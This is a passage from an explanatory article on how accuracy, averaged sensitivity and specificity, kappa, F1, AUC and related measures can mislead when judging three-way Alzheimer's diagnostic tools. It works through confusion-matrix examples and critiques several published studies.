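| Prevalence-weighted | 70.3% | 75.5% |
| Micro | 70.3% | 85.1% |

Weighted sensitivity always equals overall accuracy. Each diagnosis's sensitivity is its number of correct answers divided by its number of people, and multiplying by that number of people turns it back into the correct answers. This extends the two-way formula for accuracy to any number of diagnoses:

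accuracy = the sum, over all diagnoses, of prevalence × sensitivity

Accuracy therefore changes with the mix of patients. If 20% of a clinic's patients were cognitively normal, 50% had MCI and 30% had dementia, and the three sensitivities stayed the same, the tool's accuracy would be 60.1%, but its macro sensitivity would still be 66.0%.

Weighted specificity is odd because it weights each diagnosis by the number of people with it, although specificity is measured in the people without it. More than half of the weight goes to the cognitively normal group, which has the lowest specificity, and this pulls the average down to 75.5%. Weighting by the number of people without each diagnosis gives 85.1%, the micro-averaged specificity.

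*MedTric*, a paper about tools that can give a patient several diagnoses at once, explains that micro averages favour tools that do well on common diagnoses, while macro averages favour tools that detect rare ones. Either can therefore mislead, depending on which diagnosis matters most. In the 881-person study, the diagnosis with the lowest sensitivity is neither the most common nor the rarest, and it can't be identified from any of the averages.

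### Why the same tool can be 70%, 80% or 85% accurate

The micro averages can be derived from accuracy by counting. Suppose a tool gives each of N people exactly one of K diagnoses and makes E errors. Every person appears in all K one-versus-rest tables. A correctly diagnosed person is a true positive in one table and a true negative in the others. A misdiagnosed person is a false negative in the table for the true diagnosis, a false positive in the table for the tool's diagnosis, and a true negative in the rest.

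Across all the tables there are N − E true positives, E false negatives and E false positives. Micro sensitivity is therefore (N − E) ÷ N, which is overall accuracy. The micro-averaged positive predictive value is the same fraction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) states this as a theorem, the "micro-collapse". The tables together contain N × (K − 1) chances for a false positive, and only E of them occur, so:

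micro specificity = 1 − (1 − accuracy) ÷ (K − 1)

Researchers can also work out the accuracy of each one-versus-rest table and take the mean. Each misdiagnosed person counts as an error in two of the K tables:

mean one-versus-rest accuracy = 1 − 2 × (1 − accuracy) ÷ K

With three diagnoses and an accuracy of 70.3%, micro specificity is 1 − 0.297 ÷ 2, or 85.1%. The accuracies of the separate tables are 77.1% for cognitively normal, 71.6% for MCI and 91.8% for dementia, with a mean of 80.2%. A developer could truthfully report the same 619 correct answers as 70% accuracy, or as 80% average accuracy across the diagnoses. A headline writer who mistook specificity for accuracy could report 85%.

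Micro specificity and mean one-versus-rest accuracy add no information to overall accuracy, because anyone who knows the overall accuracy and the number of diagnoses can calculate them. A three-way tool that misdiagnosed everyone would still have a micro specificity of 50% and a mean one-versus-rest accuracy of 33.3%. For the same overall accuracy, both figures rise with the number of diagnoses. With five diagnoses and an overall accuracy of 70%, they would be 92.5% and 88%.

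*Evaluation metrics and statistical tests for machine learning* (Rainio, Teuho and Klén, 2024), a guide for researchers, describes a neural network that sorted 560 chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19, pneumonia and tuberculosis. It reports an accuracy of 0.847 and a specificity of 0.898. The network was right about 389 of the 560 X-rays, or 69.5%, which the guide gives as its sensitivity. The 0.847 is correct under the guide's definition, which averages over four tables, one for each category, but most readers would take it to mean that the network was right about 85% of the time. It recognised only 38 of the 140 tuberculosis X-rays and labelled 96 of the others as COVID-19. *A multi-class classification model for supporting the diagnosis of type II diabetes* uses the same formula but labels the result "average accuracy", which at least alerts the reader that it is an average.

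A reader who suspects that a paper has done this can reverse the formula. The share of people who got a wrong diagnosis is the reported error multiplied by K and divided by 2. For the X-rays, 0.153 × 4 ÷ 2 is about 0.31, so the accuracy is about 69%.

### Balanced accuracy, F1, kappa and AUC

Papers often add summary measures designed to be fairer than accuracy. The table shows them for the same 881 people, next to the expected score for a tool that picks one of the three diagnoses at random.

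| Measure | This tool | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 33.3% |
| Mean one-versus-rest accuracy | 80.2% | 55.6% |
| Micro specificity | 85.1% | 66.7% |
| Balanced accuracy (sensitivities only) | 66.0% | 33.3% |
| Balanced accuracy (sensitivities and specificities) | 74.0% | 50.0% |
| Macro F1 | 0.652 | about 0.30 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.456 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | 0.650 | 0 |
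| AUC, averaged over diagnoses | 0.804 | 0.5 |

**Balanced accuracy** usually means the average of the sensitivities, which is the same as macro sensitivity. A tool cannot raise it by favouring the most common diagnosis, but a strong result for one diagnosis can still hide a weak one. A tool with a sensitivity of 66% for all three diagnoses would score the same as this one, whose sensitivities range from 45% to 84%. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 cases in three classes. Accuracy is 80.0% and the average sensitivity is 74.4%, which suggests a problem, but only the separate sensitivities show that the tool misses half of one class. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out that the score for guessing is one divided by the number of classes. A balanced accuracy of 66% is therefore much further above chance in a three-way task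 than in a two-way task.

Some Alzheimer's research uses the term differently. The rules of a forecasting competition, set out in *TADPOLE Challenge* (2018), define it as the average of sensitivity and specificity for each diagnosis, then averaged across diagnoses. By this definition, Tanzi and colleagues' tool scores 74.0%. The score varies with the mix of patients because the specificities do. According to *TADPOLE Challenge* (2020), the winning team scored 0.849 on this measure. That score is not comparable with the 0.660 that Tanzi and colleagues report, because the two measures are defined differently and the competition asked for forecasts of future diagnoses.

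**F1** is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. It equals 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). For this tool it is 0.809 for cognitively normal people, 0.496 for MCI and 0.650 for dementia, and macro F1 is the mean of the three. F1 leaves out true negatives and, because it includes predictive value, changes with prevalence. It also combines missed cases and false alarms, so it doesn't show which is more common. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use for macro F1. Some researchers average the F1 scores, and others average the sensitivities and predictive values first and calculate a single F1 from those. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. For this tool they are 0.652 and 0.655, but a reader could not know they were this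 close without the matrix.

**Cohen's kappa** adjusts accuracy for the agreement expected by chance. If the tool gave the same number of each diagnosis but assigned them at random, it would be right 45.4% of the time. Kappa is the tool's improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, (70.3 − 45.4) ÷ (100 − 45.4), or 0.456. Ordinary kappa counts all errors equally, so diagnosing a healthy person with dementia is treated the same as diagnosing them with mild impairment. Weighted kappa counts larger errors more heavily. With quadratic weights, an error of two stages counts four times as much as an error of one stage, and kappa rises to 0.650 because so few of the errors span two stages. Readers can't interpret a reported kappa unless the paper names the version used.

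**Multi-class AUC** is usually the mean of the one-versus-rest AUCs. Tanzi and colleagues' strongest single model, which uses brain-region measurements and blood tests, has a mean AUC of 0.791. Its AUC is 0.922 for dementia, 0.801 for cognitively normal people and only 0.648 for MCI, which is not far above guessing. AUC also does not show how a tool turns its scores into diagnoses. Another way of combining the same four models identified noticeably more of the people with MCI at almost the same AUC.

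### What methodologists recommend

The most detailed guidance on choosing among these measures is *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), which 73 experts in medical imaging, machine learning and statistics agreed on through repeated rounds of surveys and workshops. It covers tools that analyse images, but most of its reasoning applies equally to speech or blood data.

The group recommends overall accuracy only when the mix of diagnoses in the test data matches the mix in the people the tool will be used on and there is no reason to compensate for rare diagnoses. ADNI would probably not meet the first condition, because 58% of the 881-person sample were cognitively normal, 31% had MCI and 11% had dementia, while a memory clinic sees far fewer healthy people. The alternatives are balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation coefficient (a correlation between true and predicted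 diagnoses, 0.458 here) and expected cost. Whichever measure researchers choose, the group advises them to add one-versus-rest figures and an AUC for each diagnosis, confidence intervals and, unless there are too many diagnoses, the whole confusion matrix.

Expected cost, the least familiar of these measures, is the average cost per person once someone has decided how bad each kind of error is. If every error costs 1, it equals the error rate, 29.7%. With invented costs of 1 for an error of one stage and 4 for an error of two stages, the tool's 250 one-stage errors and 12 two-stage errors cost 298 in total, or 0.34 per person. Labelling everyone as having MCI, which uses no diagnostic information, would cost 0.69 per person, about twice as much. Errors in opposite directions can have different costs, and for Alzheimer's disease they probably should, because missing someone's dementia does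 a different kind of harm from worrying a healthy person.

Weighted kappa is the standard choice in medical imaging for ordered stages, but Maier-Hein and colleagues prefer expected cost because weighted kappa depends heavily on prevalence and can give paradoxical results with quadratic weights. Expected cost requires someone to set the costs of errors, and where nobody can estimate them, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend evaluating each diagnosis separately. There seem to be no agreed costs for confusing normal ageing, MCI and dementia, so for now the separate sensitivities and specificities are the most useful figures for most Alzheimer's tools.

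The advice seems to have been needed. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) reports that a quarter of the image-analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2022 justified their choice of measure by saying it was common, and more than half gave no justification.

### Where experts disagree

For tools that give a patient's probability of having a condition, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call a measure "proper" if the correct probabilities would, on average, get the best score. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, kappa, F1 and the Matthews coefficient are not proper at most of the thresholds that doctors would choose. Some are proper at a threshold of 50%, or at one equal to the prevalence, but these are rarely the right thresholds in medicine.

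Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with a 10% threshold for more extensive surgery. In a new group of 894 women the model underestimated the risk, so the researchers corrected its probabilities. This brought the probabilities closer to the truth, but accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient all got worse. The corrected model presumably put more women above the threshold, catching more cancers but also leading to more unnecessary surgery. Doctors who choose a 10% threshold have already accepted that trade-off, but accuracy counts a needless operation as heavily as a missed cancer.

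Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend four things: the AUC, a plot comparing predicted with observed risk, a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. Net benefit is the share of people who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives:

net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

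Here t is the threshold probability. In the ovarian example, before the correction, 414 true positives and 164 false positives give a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for operating extensively on everyone, so at this threshold the model is only slightly better than no model.

Their argument also applies to the blood-test guideline's thresholds of 90% sensitivity and 75% or 90% specificity. They accept that a minimum sensitivity sounds reasonable, but say it has no basis in decision theory, because reaching it could require very different probability thresholds depending on prevalence and specificity. The guideline panel would presumably answer that clinics need a simple rule for choosing between tests. Both positions seem partly reasonable, but a minimum sensitivity is a poor substitute for weighing the consequences of errors.

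The two groups agree more than they appear to. Van Calster and four of his co-authors also co-wrote *Metrics Reloaded*, which includes net benefit and advises checking probabilities where they matter. They disagree more about rare conditions. Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest that average precision, a measure based on sensitivity and positive predictive value, may suit these better than AUC. Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that AUC is misleading when a condition is rare, and object that average precision ignores true negatives. Their paper covers only outcomes with two categories. They say the principles carry over to more diagnoses, but they do not work out a net benefit for a three-way tool, which would need thresholds for several decisions at once.

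The choice of measure can change how good a tool looks. Tanzi and colleagues' combined tool raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3% and macro F1 from 0.590 to 0.652, compared with its strongest single model. Log-loss, which penalises a tool for giving the true diagnosis a low probability and is proper in Van Calster's sense, barely changed, from 0.714 to 0.710. The average gap between the tool's stated confidence and how often it was right grew from 0.054 to 0.094. The combined tool chose better diagnoses, but it would have given a doctor very little extra help in judging how far to trust each one.

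## Why can overall accuracy be high while one diagnosis is usually missed?

Each diagnosis counts toward overall accuracy in proportion to its share of the people tested, so missing every case of one diagnosis lowers accuracy by no more than that share. In the 881-person ADNI sample that Tanzi and colleagues used, a program that called everyone cognitively normal would be right for 512 people, or 58%. A tool that correctly classified every normal person and everyone with dementia, but never diagnosed MCI, would reach 69%, about one point below the 70.3% of their combined tool.

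Tools tend to miss the same diagnosis because the groups differ in size, people with MCI resemble those in the groups on either side, and the usual rule for turning scores into a diagnosis favours the largest group. These causes act together, and no study separates them completely.

### Unequal class sizes

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error. If most of the training cases come from one group, classifying that group correctly is often the easiest way to do this.

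Tanzi and colleagues' MRI-only model had an accuracy of 64.9%, about seven points higher than if it had called everyone normal. It correctly identified 439 of the 512 cognitively normal people and 58 of the 97 with dementia, but only 75 of the 272 with MCI, a sensitivity of 27.6%. It classified 163 of the people with MCI as normal. More than three-quarters of its correct classifications were of cognitively normal people.

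The researchers had already tried to compensate for group size with class weights, which scaled each error during training in inverse proportion to the size of the person's group. With this mix of people, an error on someone with dementia counted about 5.3 times as much as an error on a normal person, and an error on someone with MCI about 1.9 times as much. The model still missed nearly three-quarters of the people with MCI. Group size cannot be the whole explanation, because the model found 60% of the people with dementia, a much smaller group.

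The effect of group size is easier to see in data from NACC, the American collection of research-centre records. *Alzheimer's Disease Brain Network Mining* (Moayedikia and Fin, 2025) tested twelve standard methods on 289 people, 63% of them cognitively normal. The other possible diagnoses were MCI, dementia, and impairment that does not meet the criteria for MCI. Eleven of the twelve methods had accuracies between 61% and 71%, with kappas (agreement beyond chance) between 0.05 and 0.33. One method had an accuracy of 63.7% and a kappa of 0.310. Another, which classified nearly everyone as normal, had a slightly higher accuracy of 64.4% but a kappa of only 0.053.

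Moayedikia and Fin conclude that kappa should replace accuracy as the main measure for such data. Kappa exposes the problem but doesn't show which diagnosis is being missed. Among the standard methods, the one with the highest kappa (0.329) also had the highest accuracy (71.3%). It found 181 of the 182 normal people and 23 of the 38 with dementia, but only 1 of the 58 with MCI.

### A kappa of 0.97

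Moayedikia and Fin report an accuracy of 98.4% and a kappa of 0.970 for their own method on the same task. The method links people with similar scans and test results in a network, then spreads the known diagnoses through the network to people without one. The paper presents these as results for the 289 people held out for testing, but they are hard to reconcile with its other tables. This table combines figures from their experiment on how many diagnoses the method needs.

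| Share of diagnoses supplied | Accuracy on people whose diagnosis the researchers supplied | Accuracy on the others | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.8% | 61.1% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 99.1% | 63.2% | 81.1% |
| 80% | 98.9% | 64.0% | 91.9% |
| 100% | 98.4% | no one left to test | 98.4% |

Each reported accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, weighted by the share of diagnoses supplied. With 80% supplied, for example, it is 0.8 × 98.9 + 0.2 × 64.0 = 91.9%. Reported accuracy therefore rises mainly because the method is scored on more people whose diagnoses it already had. Its accuracy on everyone else never passed 64.4%, about the same as calling everyone normal.

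The kappa of 0.970 most likely measures how well the method returns the diagnoses it was given. Each supplied diagnosis stays in the calculation throughout, so returning it is easy. The paper's tests of different settings support this explanation. With the number of neighbours used in the main experiments and every training diagnosis available, accuracy was 66.4% and kappa was 0.188. No setting tested gave a kappa above 0.22, which is lower than the best standard method's kappa. The counts for each diagnosis add up to 277 correct out of 289, or 95.8%, which doesn't match the headline result either.

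### Overlap between MCI and its neighbours

Many people with MCI have scans and blood results much like those of people with normal cognition, and some have results like those of people with dementia. If the groups were easier to tell apart, their sizes would matter much less, because a model could learn to recognise MCI even from few cases.

An invented example shows how overlap and group size combine. Suppose a scan gives each person a single severity score. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 0 for normal people, 1 for MCI and 3 for dementia. The groups are the same sizes as in the ADNI sample. A tool needs two cutoffs, one between normal and MCI and one between MCI and dementia.

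| Aim of the cutoffs | Scores called MCI | Sensitivity, normal | Sensitivity, MCI | Sensitivity, dementia | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall accuracy | 1.13 to 2.52 | 87% | 38% | 69% | 70% |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.50 to 2.00 | 69% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| Highest accuracy that still finds 80% of people with MCI | 0.07 to 2.98 | 53% | 80% | 51% | 61% |

No tool that uses only this score can be more accurate than the one in the first row, which misses 62% of the people with MCI. Because the MCI group is in the middle, the tool misses people whose scores fall beyond either cutoff, while for each of the other groups there is only one cutoff to cross. A tool that finds 80% of the people with MCI is at most 61% accurate, three points above calling everyone normal, and it misses nearly half of each of the other groups.

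The first row happens to be close to the results of Tanzi and colleagues' combined tool, which found 45% of the people with MCI at the same accuracy. Real scans contain far more information than one score, so the match doesn't prove that their tool had reached its limit. But they argue that it was close, because neither learning the weights of the four models from the data nor adding information about where the models disagreed brought any real improvement. They conclude that better results would need new information, such as changes between visits or spinal-fluid measurements.

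### The decision rule and its weights

Most tools estimate a probability for each diagnosis and choose the most probable one. If the probabilities are correct, this rule gives the best possible overall accuracy, but it can be a poor rule for a clinic. Suppose a tool gives someone a 45% chance of being normal, a 40% chance of MCI and a 15% chance of dementia. It will classify that person as normal, despite estimating a 55% chance of some impairment.

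A developer can change the rule without retraining the model by multiplying each probability by a weight before choosing. A common choice is to divide each probability by that group's share of the sample. For a person with probabilities of 55%, 40% and 5%, this gives 0.95 for normal, 1.30 for MCI and 0.45 for dementia, so the answer changes from normal to MCI. This is the second row of the invented example. Dividing by the group's share treats all groups as equally important, which is also a judgement about how much each kind of error matters, and not necessarily the right one.

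Tanzi and colleagues tested an alternative to their combined tool, designed to favour mild cognitive impairment (MCI). A small model combines the outputs of the same four models, with strong class weights that make errors on MCI cases count more in training. Its weights and settings came from training data only.

| | Combined tool | MCI-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 67.2% |
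| Balanced accuracy | 66.0% | 61.4% |
| Sensitivity, normal | 83.8% | 77.0% |
| Sensitivity, MCI | 45.2% | 53.7% |
| Sensitivity, dementia | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| Errors between normal and dementia | 12 | 5 |

The MCI-weighted version correctly identified 23 more people with MCI, but 35 fewer normal people and 15 fewer people with dementia. The AUC, averaged over the diagnoses, was almost the same (0.803 against 0.804), so the new version apparently moved the boundaries between diagnoses without separating the groups any better.

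The researchers justify the version by arguing that calling someone with MCI normal is a worse error than the reverse. This is reasonable, but the version only reduced the number of people with MCI called normal from 116 to 108. The other 15 of the 23 additional people with MCI it correctly identified were people whom the combined tool had labelled as having dementia. If a clinic only wanted to know who was impaired, the version would raise sensitivity from 67.8% to 70.5% but lower specificity from 83.8% to 77.0%. That seems a poor trade-off for most purposes, though the version does have the benefit that it confuses normal people with those who have dementia less often.

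Another of their experiments shows that choosing a tool by its accuracy can make the problem worse. They calibrated a version of the small model, adjusting its probabilities to match how often each diagnosis occurred. One standard calibration method raised accuracy from 68.7% to 70.0% but cut sensitivity for MCI from 45.6% to 22.1%. It also doubled the number of times the model confused normal cognition with dementia, from 9 to 18. Tanzi and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration samples, which consisted mostly of cognitively normal people.

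### An EEG tool with 80% accuracy

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable and efficient deep learning framework for EEG-based diagnosis*, built a tool that classifies EEG recordings as Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or healthy. Frontotemporal dementia mainly damages the front and sides of the brain, and often begins with changes in behaviour or personality. The recordings came from 88 people at a Greek hospital: 36 with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping six-second segments and measured how the signal's power was divided among six frequency bands. A neural network then classified each segment.

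The abstract gives an accuracy of 80.34% for the three-way task. The paper's counts for each class are very uneven.

| Class, as the paper names it | Test segments | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 1,876 | 1,693 | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Frontotemporal | 1,597 | 1,594 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Healthy | 1,106 | 392 | 35% | 95% | 68% |

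The tool labelled 712 of the 1,106 "healthy" segments, nearly two-thirds, as Alzheimer's. Healthy segments make up only 24% of the test set, so these errors lowered overall accuracy by about 16 points. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, is 75%.

Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to data imbalance. That is probably only part of the reason, because the largest class was just 1.7 times the size of the smallest. The tool's AUC for the "healthy" class was 0.85, so its scores separated healthy segments from the others fairly well. Yet it assigned most healthy segments to Alzheimer's, which suggests that the decision rule contributed too.

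### Were two of the labels swapped?

The counts in the paper suggest that it exchanged the names "healthy" and "frontotemporal" in the three-way results. This is an inference, and Khan and colleagues do not mention an error. There are several reasons to believe it:

- In the two-way task of Alzheimer's against healthy, the healthy class has 1,596 segments. In the task that merges the two dementias, the merged class has 2,983 segments, which is the 1,876 Alzheimer's segments plus 1,107 others. These figures give about 1,600 healthy segments and 1,100 frontotemporal ones, the reverse of the three-way table.
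- There were more healthy participants than participants with frontotemporal dementia. Miltiadous, Tzimourta and colleagues (2023), in *A Dataset of Scalp EEG Recordings of Alzheimer's Disease*, who published the recordings, list 402 minutes from healthy people and 276.5 from people with frontotemporal dementia. These are 35% and 24% of the total. The classes named frontotemporal and healthy in the three-way test have 35% and 24% of the segments.
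- In the two-way task, the tool mistook only 7 of about 1,600 healthy segments for Alzheimer's. It is hard to see why adding a third option would make it mistake 64% of them.
- Confusion between the two dementias is more plausible. *Interpretable self-supervised transformers for resting-state EEG analysis in Alzheimer's disease* describes another three-way EEG model, whose remaining errors were mostly between Alzheimer's and frontotemporal dementia. It rarely misclassified healthy people.

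The paper's figures are too inconsistent to settle the matter. Its table for frontotemporal dementia versus healthy lists about 1,600 segments for each class, but the text on that task lists 1,106 for the healthy class. Checking the original data file would resolve the discrepancy.

The accuracy is 80.34% whether the printed names are right or swapped, but the consequences for patients are very different. If the names are right, the tool would label most of a healthy person's recording as Alzheimer's, and that person could face serious worry and a needless scan or lumbar puncture. It would also call nearly one in ten Alzheimer's segments healthy. If the names are swapped, the tool almost never gives a healthy person a false alarm, but it mistakes frontotemporal dementia for Alzheimer's about two-thirds of the time. The patient would learn that they had dementia but be told the wrong cause.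 Their family might prepare for the wrong illness, and a doctor who relied on the result might consider anti-amyloid drugs that could not help.

These percentages describe six-second segments, and a tool would have to combine the results from a whole recording to diagnose a person. They are also probably too favourable, because the researchers seem to have divided the data by segment, which would put parts of one person's recording in both the training and test sets. *The AHEPA EEG benchmark* (Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 studies of the same recordings and links weaker test designs with accuracies 7 to 10 points higher.

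### Rebalancing with synthetic cases

Khan and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance with SMOTE, a widely used technique that creates artificial cases for the smaller classes. It takes a real case, picks one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

new case = case + λ × (neighbour − case), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

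With SMOTE, sensitivity for the "healthy" class rose from 35% to 58%, while sensitivity for Alzheimer's fell from 90% to 71% and accuracy from 80.34% to 77.45%. The paper describes this as a significant improvement for all classes, but the F1 score for Alzheimer's dropped from 0.79 to 0.67.

The two accuracies come from different test sets. After rebalancing, every class had 1,876 test segments, so the test set itself appears to contain synthetic cases, including 770 of the "healthy" ones. Making the classes equal changes accuracy even if the model stays the same. The original model, with its sensitivities unchanged, would score about 75% on an equal mix. The rebalanced model's sensitivities average about 76%, so by this measure SMOTE helped very slightly. (The reported 77.45% is a little higher than those sensitivities allow on an equal mix, and the paper does not explain why.)

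Synthetic cases in a test set also raise the possibility that Khan and colleagues applied SMOTE before dividing the data. In that case, some training cases would lie on a line between test cases. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues estimate in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) that 37% of studies that use SMOTE make this mistake. They cite a re-examination of more than 20 studies that predicted preterm birth, in which near-perfect scores fell sharply once researchers split the data first.

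Even when researchers use SMOTE correctly, it seems to have much the same effect as moving the threshold. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling across many datasets and types of model. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of comparisons on a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, but in only 49.7% on AUC. With two strong types of model, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE on the first measure. Class weights gave about the same results as SMOTE.

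Training a model on equal numbers of each class also makes its predicted probabilities for the rare condition too high, because the condition is more common in the training data than in practice. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets with about 606,000 patients. SMOTE lowered AUC by 0.01, and every rebalancing method they tried made the predicted risks less accurate.

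*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) is more favourable to SMOTE. In five public datasets, SMOTE distorted the probabilities only slightly, its gains in discrimination usually outweighed the distortion, and a single recalibration step corrected it. Randomly discarding cases from the larger class was much more harmful. Andersen and colleagues' evidence seems the better guide for medicine because it comes from more datasets, all of them clinical. Recalibrating a tool with three diagnoses also makes its probabilities reflect the true group sizes again, so if the tool picks the most probable diagnosis, it may go back to missing the smaller group, much as happened in Tanzi and colleagues' calibration experiment.

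Most of this research covers tasks with only two classes. Intharah and colleagues cite a benchmark of 57 datasets in which resampling was more competitive when there were more than two classes, so it may work somewhat better for Alzheimer's staging than these results suggest. For now, the sensible first step is to use the data without resampling and choose the weights in the decision rule according to how serious each type of error is.

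### When is a low sensitivity for MCI fair?

A low sensitivity for MCI is sometimes reasonable, because MCI has no sharp boundaries and the people who have it differ greatly. Tanzi and colleagues cite estimates that between 40% and 75% of people with MCI go on to develop Alzheimer's dementia, depending on the population and how doctors made the diagnosis. The rest may stay stable or have some other problem. In the trial of the PrecivityAD2 blood test, only 54% of the people with MCI had amyloid, so a tool that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease would find little in many of the others.

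Doctors also diagnose MCI partly from cognitive tests, which Tanzi and colleagues' models were not given. Two people with identical scans can have different diagnoses because one of them did better on a memory test. If specialists would disagree about a person's diagnosis, no tool can match the recorded one every time.

Developers need to support this defence with evidence. If it is right, most errors should fall between neighbouring stages, as 250 of the combined tool's 262 errors did. Two specialists who diagnose the same people independently should also disagree most often about the people the tool gets wrong. Follow-up would provide the strongest evidence. If the people with MCI whom a tool called normal mostly stayed stable for years, the label was probably less accurate than the tool. If they progressed to dementia as often as other people with MCI, the tool missed real disease.

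A sensitivity of 45% may be close to the best that scans and blood tests allow, but a clinic using the tool to find early impairment would still miss more than half of the people with MCI. Tanzi and colleagues suggest predicting a position on a continuous scale of severity, with a measure of uncertainty, so that the result shows when a person is near the border between two diagnoses. Doctors could then set cutoffs for each decision.

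The defence that the border between stages is ill-defined is much weaker for frontotemporal dementia, which is a separate disease with its own pattern of damage, not a stage of Alzheimer's. If the EEG paper did swap its labels, its 35% sensitivity is for frontotemporal dementia, and an ill-defined border between stages cannot explain it.

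## Why do two-way tasks score higher than three-way tasks?

A tool that chooses between two diagnoses has fewer ways to be wrong than one that chooses among three. Researchers also tend to create the two-way task by leaving out people with MCI, who are the hardest to classify, so only the clearest cases remain. This exclusion matters more in practice than the number of diagnoses, because a clinic cannot leave those patients out.

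Most published research uses two-way, or binary, tasks. In *Artificial neural networks fighting real neural decline*, Mou, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 156 studies from 2010 to 2024 that combined at least two kinds of data, such as MRI and PET. They report that over 90% of the studies on detecting Alzheimer's used two-way tasks, most often dementia against normal, MCI against normal, or dementia against MCI. Their chart shows 167 two-way tasks and 17 with more diagnoses. The total of 184 exceeds the number of studies, so the 90% is probably a share of tasks. A study that tested three pairs of diagnoses would then count three times, making the imbalance look somewhat larger than it is.

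*MVMGNN* (2026) describes an MRI tool built on ADNI data from 743 people across all three groups, but the researchers still tested it on three separate pairs of groups.

### How large is the gap?

Resen and colleagues reviewed 70 studies of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, mostly on MRI scans. Tools that separated normal people from people with Alzheimer's dementia usually had accuracies above 90%. Accuracy was roughly 70–85% for three-way staging and for predicting which people with MCI would progress, though one part of the review gives 60% as the lower end for staging. Most errors were between neighbouring categories. *Machine learning of neuroimaging for assisted diagnosis of cognitive impairment and dementia*, an earlier review of 111 studies published between 2006 and 2016, also found that accuracy was highest for dementia against normal and poor for the three-way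 task.

These ranges come from different studies of different people, so part of the gap could be due to differences in the data. Studies that ran both kinds of task on the same data are better evidence. Resen and colleagues cite one whose accuracy fell from 96% for dementia versus normal to 82% for three diagnoses. Mou and colleagues' review lists three more, by Song and colleagues, Goenka and Tiwari, and Tang and colleagues, all of which combined MRI with PET. *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (Nicolae and Mocanu, 2026) also ran both kinds of task, using a tool that combined an MRI scan with measurements of brain volume.

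| Study | Dementia or normal | MCI or normal | Dementia or MCI | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 94.1% | 88.5% | 84.8% | 74.5% |
| Goenka and Tiwari | 97.3% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Tang and colleagues | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| Nicolae and Mocanu | 83.3% | 78.6% | not given | 73.0% |

Three-way accuracy is the lowest figure in every row, even where all the figures are very high. Tanzi and colleagues warn that very high three-way accuracies often come with signs of over-optimistic testing, so the second and third rows may be a poor guide to what a clinic could expect. The bottom row comes from a single training run and only 63 test scans, and its confidence intervals overlap.

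### Fewer ways to be wrong

Two-way tasks score higher partly because guesses are right more often when there are fewer options. Kappa corrects for this. On Nicolae and Mocanu's test set of 21 scans from each group, kappa was 0.67 for dementia versus normal, 0.57 for MCI versus normal and 0.60 for the three-way task. By that measure, the three-way result was slightly better than the one for MCI versus normal, although its accuracy was almost six percentage points lower.

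Three-way tasks also score lower because the tool has to tell each person apart from two other groups at once. In Song and colleagues' study, the error rates on the three two-way tasks were 5.9%, 11.5% and 15.2%. Each person belongs to two of the three pairs, so if the groups were the same size and nobody was misclassified in both pairs, the three-way error rate would be two-thirds of the sum, about 22%. The accuracy would then be about 78%, not far above the 74.5% they reported.

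### Leaving out the middle

Sensitivity and specificity depend on how ill the people with the condition are and how healthy the people without it are. If a study tests a tool only on people with obvious dementia and people with no problems, both figures come out higher than they would among ordinary patients. Methodologists call this spectrum bias because the study covers only part of the spectrum of severity.

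Tanzi and colleagues' matrix of 881 people shows how large the effect can be. The table below reuses their combined tool's diagnoses. The top three rows each leave out one group, both as a true diagnosis and as an answer the tool can give. The next two rows keep everyone but merge two of the diagnoses.

| Question | People counted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia or normal (MCI deleted) | 508 | 95.7% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
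| MCI or normal (dementia deleted) | 742 | 51.5% | 85.3% | 74.4% |
| Dementia or MCI (normal deleted) | 250 | 71.3% | 78.8% | 76.0% |
| Dementia or not | 881 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Impaired or not | 881 | 67.8% | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| Which of the three? | 881 | | | 70.3% |

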